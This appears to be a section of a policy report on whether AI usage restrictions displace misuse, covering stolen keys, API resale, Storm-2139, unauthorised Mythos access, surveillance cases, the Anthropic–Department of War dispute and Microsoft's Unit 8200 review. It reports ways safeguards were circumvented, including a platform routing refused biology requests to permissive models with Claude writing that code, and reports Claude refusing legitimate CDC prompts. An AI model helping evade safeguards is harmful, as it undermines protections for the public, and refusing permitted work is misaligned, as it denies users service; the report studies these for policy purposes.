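Anthropic described one group that did try to reach a restricted model. The Russian-speaking gang had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies, and had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. It then broke into an AI company's testing system and took keys for several providers' models. It later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of using a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The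 gang tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed.

If the gang had succeeded, the harm would have counted toward N, the new harm that special access creates, because the gang was after the unreleased model. The campaign still did some damage because the company with the testing system lost its keys. A restricted model can make its testers and suppliers more attractive targets even if nobody ever steals access to it.

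The size of the resale market is a poor measure of displaced misuse. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so a programmer in Shanghai may buy resold access to write an ordinary app. That breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't misuse as defined here. But resellers make vetting much harder. Anthropic found one account, created with a randomly generated email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. An identity check on that account would at best have identified the reseller.

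Buyers' own accounts can also end up on the market. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model. Its software stole the buyers' real Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over a similar operation, run by a network it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that members used customers' exposed credentials to get into their accounts on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses. It also alleged that they altered what the service would do and resold access with instructions for making prohibited content. The results included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and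 Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. A court order had already allowed it to seize a website the network relied on.

The Storm-2139 case is stronger evidence of displacement than the hacktivist's campaign, because the network was selling content that the service was supposed to block. The safeguards must have created some of the demand, but the case doesn't show how many buyers had first tried an ordinary account and been refused, or how many would have given up if Storm-2139 hadn't existed. Some may have wanted a cheap image generator and not cared whose account it used.

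The case also shows why people steal business accounts even when the safeguards are no looser than those on public accounts. Business accounts can have large spending limits, and unusual traffic may attract less attention at a company that already sends many requests.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg first reported this, based on a person familiar with the group, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic has publicly confirmed only part of the account. The table draws on SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026), and a state government bulletin,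 the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026).

| | What Anthropic said | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Route | It was investigating a report of access through one outside vendor's environment | A member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models |
| Who and when | No details | A few members of a private online forum, from the day Anthropic announced the model |
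| Use | No details | Regular use, but not for cyberattacks |
| Extent | No sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems | Access to other unreleased Anthropic models as well |
| Outcome | It had revoked the access and had no other access concerns, according to the California bulletin | The group still had access when the story appeared |

Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes a group using the model where it was hosted, not copying it, although the headline says the group "leaked" it. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, so monitoring may partly explain its good behaviour.

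Nobody has reported any harm from the incident, and there is no sign that the group's members had been blocked elsewhere. They seem to have targeted Mythos because it was new and restricted. Any harm would again have counted under N. Stricter vetting of the model's official partners wouldn't have helped, because the group reportedly got access through a contractor that tested models for Anthropic.

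David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach was almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports this. If 2,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 86%. This is a reason to limit the number of users at each approved customer, as Anthropic's later cyber programme does in its upper tiers. Lindner also concluded that if a random forum had got in, China must have done so already. That may be true, but the forum's access isn't evidence that China had access too.

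### The surveillance platform in Mali

Stolen keys stop working when somebody cancels them, but a developer can't shut off a model running on the user's own computers. A case from Mali shows how this affects a ban.

Anthropic found that one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks, and it can produce an intelligence file on any phone number without requiring a court order. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

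Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work being done with Claude, but it couldn't stop the platform, which the agency had installed on its own premises with local models that don't depend on Anthropic.

However, the case is a poor example of displacement. An intelligence service that intercepts a whole country's calls has an obvious reason to keep them off a foreign company's servers, and it might have chosen local models even if Claude had no restrictions. The consultant also did the design work through an ordinary subscription, so the failure was in general access. No provider could do much once the platform was in place, but if Claude had refused early on, the consultant might have turned to another coding model, or might have taken longer to deliver a worse platform.

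Two weapons cases in the same study are similar. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group had already built simulation tools that could run offline by the time Anthropic banned it. A defence researcher in China ran a privately hosted model alongside Claude while writing software for attacking air defences, so the researcher didn't need to find a replacement after the ban.

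### Do open models answer what closed models refuse?

A blocked user gains from switching models only if some models answer requests that others refuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) found large differences between models. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI labs, businesses and governments, and so benefits if customers think models need it. In September 2026 they gave six models 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Another AI model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

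The leading open-weight model produced violations on about 814 of the prompts (44%). Every closed model (one that users can reach only through a provider) did so on under 16%, and the two best did so on under 1%.

The test measured how readily the models complied, not how useful their answers would be. A weak model can comply but write an attack that doesn't work. The test also used only single messages, whereas real attackers rephrase and follow up. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is in practice, because nobody can ban a person for trying 500 times on a private computer, and that person can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

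Oathout and colleagues say that when a closed model refuses, "the attacker will turn to a more permissive model". Their experiment can't confirm this because it tested models, not attackers, but it does show that a more permissive model is available. It also shows that a blocked user might gain a lot by switching between closed models, since the most permissive one answered many times as many prompts as the two strictest.

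Attackers do use open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), which are the two routes discussed here. The published accounts don't include how many attackers used each route, or whether any of them had first tried a closed model and been refused.

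NCSC considered cost an important factor. In its earlier forecast, it expected most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models because few have the money, data and expertise to make the most of AI themselves. An attacker who chooses an open model because it is free would choose it whether or not Claude refused hacking requests.

Some evidence suggests that attackers choose certain models partly for their weak safeguards. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said that some used older models whose "safeguards are easy to overcome". In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw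 within 90 minutes.

That attack suggests an older model can be good enough against a badly defended target. In the earlier formula, v (the harm per case after a move to another supplier) may already be close to 1 for simple attacks. It is probably lower for attacks on well-defended systems, where the best models have a bigger advantage. That advantage may not last. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon match the cyber abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

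### Cases where a restriction did cause a move

To show that a restriction displaced a user, an investigator needs to know that the provider blocked the user, that the user then went elsewhere, and ideally why. Anthropic has a few cases that come close to showing this.

The clearest case is a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude access to AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a grant application for experiments that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The platform's developer knew that such blocks annoyed the scientists, and added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. A later version of the platform sent biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and the developer wrote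 a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, so this may not have been misuse. But it is unusually good evidence of displacement, because the developer's code records the reason for the move.

| Who moved | What blocked them | Where they went |
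|---|---|---|
| The biology platform's users | Claude's biological safeguards | A competitor's model, then other permissive models |
| The platform's operator | Account bans | Consumer subscriptions under new identities |
| Alibaba, which was copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models | A ban on nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | A second pool of fraudulent Claude accounts |
| Zhipu, which was trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities | Fable's cyber safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model |

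None of these moves was clearly to a bespoke deployment. The closest case was that of the platform's users, who kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The platform had used such a service before the ban, so this was an existing route that stayed open. It is still a warning about custom deployments, because the arrangement hid the content of the requests from the company trying to stop them.

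Some users were worse off after moving. The bird flu researcher described earlier, for example, ended up with two of Anthropic's weakest models.

These cases can't show what share of blocked users move elsewhere. Most involve organisations with staff, money and a strong reason to continue, the group criminologists would expect to move. Anthropic can catch a banned user who returns, and it sometimes finds evidence of a switch to a rival, but the cases leave out people who gave up or quietly downloaded an open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude altogether to escape its monitoring. Those attackers would be avoiding monitoring rather than refusals, so even counting them would do little to measure the effect of a particular restriction.

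### How to measure displacement

To find out whether security cameras push crime elsewhere, criminologists usually compare the area that got cameras with the streets around it and with a similar area that got none. AI companies could do something similar by introducing a new restriction in different countries a few weeks apart. During the gap, rival providers and companies that host open models would look for a rise in the blocked kind of request from countries where the restriction had already started. The companies would need to agree beforehand on what to count, and they could share totals without revealing anyone's conversations.

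This would miss models running on private machines. Police and security firms could supply some of this information when they seize an attacker's computer, by recording which models the attacker had tried, in what order, and what each one refused. Researchers would learn more about why attackers choose open models from twenty such histories than from another count of how many do.

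## Who sets the limits when the customer is the US military?

The military mostly sets the limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for "all lawful uses", because it wanted to keep its bans on two such uses. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk and turned to suppliers that accepted the "all lawful uses" terms. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal. The dispute was about which uses a contract should permit, so it doesn't provide data on how many harms occurred.

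### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was much looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, going beyond the exceptions the company had announced in 2024. But it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system picks a target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met, and fires without human involvement.

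| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The department's AI office awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | In talks about a new military AI platform, the department asks Anthropic to drop all its usage limits |
| 9 January 2026 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
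| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses to drop its last two limits |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic receives the letters |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one designation |
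| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Hegseth told Anthropic that he might exclude it as a security risk, or might do the opposite and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude, on the grounds that the model was essential to security. Trump announced his ban more than an hour before the deadline.

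The two sides may have been close to agreeing on wording. Hegseth's designation is dated 3 March. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

Anthropic and the department had more trouble agreeing on who would interpret the limits. Michael said Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. A commander in the middle of an operation could see this as a veto, even if Anthropic saw it as flexibility. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the department was already citing the episode as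 a reason for distrust.

### Why two courts reached different answers

Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of supply chain risk. The older one, which the California court considered, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The 2018 law, challenged in the D.C. Circuit, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology. An American company that openly refuses a contract term fits the second definition more easily than the first, but doesn't obviously fit either.

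In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. She found that Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

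In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department had good reason to worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The argument about the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

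Michael's memo justifying the designation offers some support for both readings of the motive. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law, and increased further when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Refusing a contract term can be a business reason to exclude a supplier, but complaining to journalists doesn't make a model less reliable.

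Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

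In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court does, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

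The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that says no to it, so neither ruling settles who should decide how the military uses AI.

### The department's case and Anthropic's

The department's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

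There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set the limits. Suppose a warship uses a model to help shoot down incoming missiles, and the crew has only seconds to respond. If the contract bans "lethal autonomous warfare", the captain needs to know in advance whether an automatic response counts. With four suppliers and four lists of banned uses, the captain would also need to know which company's model was running. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, which backs the administration's position. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

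Anthropic's case is partly about what its models can do. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails. The company didn't think Claude was reliable enough for an unsupervised lethal system, where one mistake could kill many people. That belief gave it a good reason not to sell Claude for that use.

Anthropic made a different argument about surveillance. It told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, investigators once needed days to piece together one person's movements and friendships from scattered records, but a model could do it for millions of people. A rule that seemed adequate when surveillance took so much labour may no longer protect anyone, and a promise to obey it would not help much.

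I find the reliability argument a stronger reason for a supplier to set limits, because the supplier has expertise that the customer lacks. But the argument is temporary, since models improve and the department can test them itself. Anthropic has no special authority to say what the law on surveillance should be. But the people under surveillance aren't party to the contract and may never learn of it, so somebody has to raise the problem before the system exists.

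The department's need for certainty justifies buying from someone else, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the department could reject a model that didn't meet its needs without making a damaging declaration about the company, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department can reply that not buying Claude wouldn't stop its contractors from building Claude into military systems. That justifies a ban on using Claude in those systems, but not Hegseth's original order that military contractors end all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

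### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on 27 February, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account of the agreement, the department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", with limits on the two subjects Anthropic had raised. The department may not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

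OpenAI's surveillance limit is fairly close to Anthropic's. Its weapons limit is weaker, because it bans only what existing rules already ban. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes wouldn't loosen the limit. That doesn't help if the original rules were too permissive.

OpenAI relies more on the refusals, classifiers and cleared staff described earlier. In a leaked memo to employees, which the California court quoted, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, and the memo became public without the technical details needed to judge his claim.

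Less is public about the other two companies' terms. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to press reports in February. Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports in April. Its reported terms include wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but give Google no right to veto lawful operations. If those reports are accurate, the terms describe how the models should be used but give Google little power to enforce that.

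Hegseth was blunter, telling Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

### Which limits can anyone check?

These agreements combine three kinds of limit. A *contractual ban* can forbid uses that the law allows. A *technical safeguard* that the provider keeps running can refuse, block or flag a request. A *promise to follow existing law* forbids only what the law already forbids.

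Suppose an intelligence unit buys phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to list everyone who regularly attends protests in an American city. If the unit's lawyers conclude that this is legal, a promise to follow the law would not stop it. A contractual ban on mass surveillance would forbid it, but the model would still produce the list. A classifier might block the request if its developer had built it to recognise this kind of work.

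| Limit | What happens when the customer crosses it | Who can check on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban | The customer breaches the contract, but nothing stops the use | The department; the supplier only if somebody tells it |
| Safeguard the provider runs | The system may refuse, block or flag the request | The provider's cleared staff, as far as the department gives them access |
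| Promise to follow existing law | The customer breaks the law, if a court or inspector agrees | The department's lawyers and inspectors, Congress and the courts |

Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. Claude Gov, the version the company made for national security customers, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The department could have broken both limits without Anthropic knowing. Its fear of a corporate veto therefore looks exaggerated, at least for models it had already installed, and Anthropic's limits look like weak protection against misuse.

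An outside reviewer of the kind suggested earlier for businesses could still use the monitor's scores, but the department would have to agree to the review.

Trained refusals are easier to check, because testers can send a model sample requests before anyone installs it. The department and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model this way. Refusals also keep working on a network with no outside connection. But they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

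The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could discourage suppliers from training refusals into their models. The majority treated Claude's past refusals as evidence that it might fail the department, and OpenAI's models also have trained refusals. The ruling doesn't require the department to exclude OpenAI, since the Secretary chooses when to use the power. But the trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A supplier that wants to avoid trouble might remove refusals the department finds inconvenient and keep only written promises.

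### Was misuse at stake?

Neither of Anthropic's limits neatly matches this report's definition of misuse. Its concern about reliability was mostly about accidents, such as an autonomous weapon mistaking a school bus for a military truck. Using such weapons to attack civilians deliberately would be misuse.

Mass surveillance is closer to misuse, though people disagree about when it is harmful. An agency that tracks protesters to intimidate them intends harm, while an agency searching the same records for a bomber doesn't, even if it collects far too much about everyone else.

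The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, it gave up a supplier to preserve options it didn't plan to use. That could be rational, since a military may want those options in a war it hasn't foreseen. But the dispute is then poor evidence of what the department was doing.

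Public accounts of military use are also vague. The D.C. Circuit referred to a disagreement over Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation", and Michael described the use as part of the department's warfighting systems. Separately, Fox News reported that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. These accounts don't establish what a particular model contributed to a particular attack, or whether anyone misused it.

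### Did Anthropic's refusal change what the department could do?

It probably changed which models the department could use more than what it could do with them. OpenAI had a deal within hours. If the department had wanted to use AI for something legal that Anthropic prohibited, it could have looked for a supplier whose terms allowed it. In the earlier formula, that use would count towards o, the share that moves to other suppliers. The harm per case, v, would fall only if the replacement was worse at the job.

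Claude may have been hard to replace. Hegseth said it had "exquisite capabilities", and his threat to compel Anthropic to supply it suggests that he believed this. The department also gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. During that time it could keep using Claude, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits.

Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had just called Anthropic's products an unacceptable risk, but it began deploying Claude Mythos in April, according to news reports cited by the California court.

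Anthropic's refusal may have influenced other companies somewhat. OpenAI's agreement addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons, perhaps more carefully than it would have if Anthropic hadn't made both subjects national news. There is no way to tell from the published terms, because OpenAI has its own stated objections to both uses.

The punishment may influence suppliers more than the refusal did. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. The March injunction limited the immediate damage. Even so, before objecting to a military customer's misuse of its model, another supplier now has to consider more than the loss of one contract.

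## What do the Israeli military's cloud contracts show about misuse by an approved customer?

The contracts show that a provider can miss an alleged breach of its terms for years, even when the customer's data is on the provider's own servers. From 2022, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military in May 2025 and found no sign of a breach. It disabled some of the unit's services that September, after journalists had published the details. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Most of the evidence concerns storage, so the case is better evidence of how providers supervise governments than of how governments misuse AI models.

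### What the journalists reported

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence service, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into the unit's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The investigation drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

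The project followed a meeting in November 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area of Azure that the unit could use from its own bases, and by early 2022 they were working together daily. Before that, the unit's servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure it could keep the calls of millions, and several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

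According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres in July 2025, enough to hold about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. A later figure for the surveillance project alone was up to 8,000 terabytes, which would hold about 140 million hours of audio at the same rate.

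Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good reason, it found "the excuse" in the archive. Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Under the definition of misuse used here, searching the calls for a pretext to lock someone up is misuse and searching them for a planned stabbing isn't, though recording a whole population for that purpose is still mass surveillance. If the sources are right, the same archive was used for both, and outsiders can't find out how often it was used for each.

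The military replied that it works with companies under "legally supervised agreements" and follows international law. After publication it added that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statements that it sells Azure to Israel's defence ministry and later found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands.

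### How the alleged breach came to light

1. *Protests and press reports.* By spring 2025, journalists had reported growing military use of Azure and Microsoft's AI services, and employees were protesting.
2. *A first review.* Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms.
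3. *Leaks.* The August investigation identified a particular unit, a purpose, a country and a volume of data.
4. *A second review.* On 15 August Microsoft announced that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants. The investigators didn't open the ministry's files. They searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.
5. *A partial match.* Those records supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.
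6. *Enforcement.* On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's services.

Microsoft probably held most of the records from step 5 during its first review, but only the second set of investigators knew what to look for. An army that rents thousands of terabytes might be storing backups, maps or drone video, so the bill proves little until somebody says which unit rented the space and what it put there. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian because, he wrote, its outside sources "had information we could not access" due to Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers.

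*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the research group Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some engineers on the project were veterans of Unit 8200. One intelligence source told the reporters that nobody was supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives exactly what the data was, but that the executives knew the unit had run out of space for audio files and could work out the rest.

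Microsoft denied knowing about any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. Headquarters may well not have known what staff in Israel understood. That wouldn't change the result for a person in Gaza, but it would change the remedy, because a company whose local office withholds information needs another way to get it.

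### Why ordinary monitoring missed it

The monitoring described in earlier sections checks the prompts and outputs of AI models, so it would not have covered stored audio files. Scanning systems that hide prompts from the provider's staff wouldn't have helped either, and they would have sent their most detailed alerts to the customer.

Microsoft acknowledged in its May statement that it could not see into software running on customers' own machines or Israeli government cloud services bought from other companies. But the recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres, where the main obstacle to checking them was its promise not to look at customers' content.

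AI services leave more traces than storage does, but a classifier might still have missed this use. If the unit asked a model to translate an intercepted call about a family visit, the text would look like any other family conversation, with no sign that the call was recorded without either speaker's knowledge.

The public evidence about AI is also much thinner than the evidence about storage:

| | Cloud storage | AI services |
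|---|---|---|
| What journalists reported | Recordings of millions of calls, mostly in the Netherlands | A steep wartime rise in sales to the military |
| What Microsoft confirmed | The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands | The ministry used AI services, which include translation |
| What Microsoft disabled | Specified storage | Specified AI services |
| What remains unknown | How much of the data was intercepted calls | Which AI tools the unit used on the calls, and for what |

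Some press reports made stronger claims than Microsoft did. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) said the company's review had determined that its AI and cloud products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, while Microsoft said only that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit lost AI-powered analysis tools but did not describe how the unit had used them.

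Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also discusses Lavender, a military system that scores people from 1 to 100 and marks those above a threshold as targets. The article doesn't connect Lavender to Azure, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft's AI chose people to bomb.

### What Microsoft enforced, and what it left running

Microsoft relied on a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, which it says is part of its standard terms. It treated the ministry as an ordinary commercial customer, bound by its Acceptable Use Policy and AI code of conduct. It didn't say which clause the unit had broken. The Acceptable Use Policy probably mattered more for the recordings, since the code of conduct is about AI.

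In May, Microsoft had summarised the same two documents as banning uses that harm people or affect them illegally, and hadn't mentioned surveillance. The choice of rule matters when a provider won't read the customer's files. Microsoft needed only good reason to think that the unit was collecting calls on a huge scale to enforce a ban on mass surveillance, whereas proving harm would have required connecting a recording to an arrest or an airstrike.

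Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. This was a reasonable way around the privacy problem, because a provider that has promised not to look at a customer's data can still ask for an explanation, and can suspend service if the answer isn't good enough.

The suspension was narrow. Microsoft continued to sell software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation, to the ministry, and to help defend Israel against cyberattacks. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group that includes Microsoft employees, called the decision unprecedented but complained that it covered "a small subset of services to only one unit", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF pointed out that Microsoft still hadn't explained which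 services it had suspended. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether another unit could do the same work with the remaining services.

The unit may not have lost any recordings. It hastily moved the data out of the Netherlands after the August article, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, and sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also says the unit had reportedly withdrawn its data before the cut-off. Microsoft's summary cites only press reports for the planned move to a competitor. Nobody has publicly confirmed where the recordings are now.

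In the earlier formula, the increase from tens of thousands of people to millions counts toward N, the new harm that custom access creates, at least for the part of the surveillance that was misuse. If the recordings did go to Amazon, the suspension moved much of that harm to another supplier and may have ended little of it. The unit could also have bought its own servers, which one source said would have been significantly cheaper than using Azure.

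### What changed in 2026

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after Microsoft investigated whether his office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure, and that several managers in the office's governance department also left. Ynet reported that headquarters apparently feared other Israeli bodies were breaking Microsoft's terms while the local office ignored the violations. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment beyond announcing Haimovich's departure.

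The company published its final summary in early June, The National (2026) reported. Covington's factual findings hadn't changed since September. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military data and that the summary left out the departures in Israel. Microsoft promised five reforms:

- stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States
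- periodic reviews of its policies as projects and circumstances change
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous reporting channel

The last reform fits the case best, because people inside Microsoft and the unit knew things that the first review didn't find. The clearance review could also matter, because an employee whose clearance comes from a foreign government may be legally unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing, and an anonymous form won't help much then. None of the reforms lets an independent outsider inspect a running deployment.

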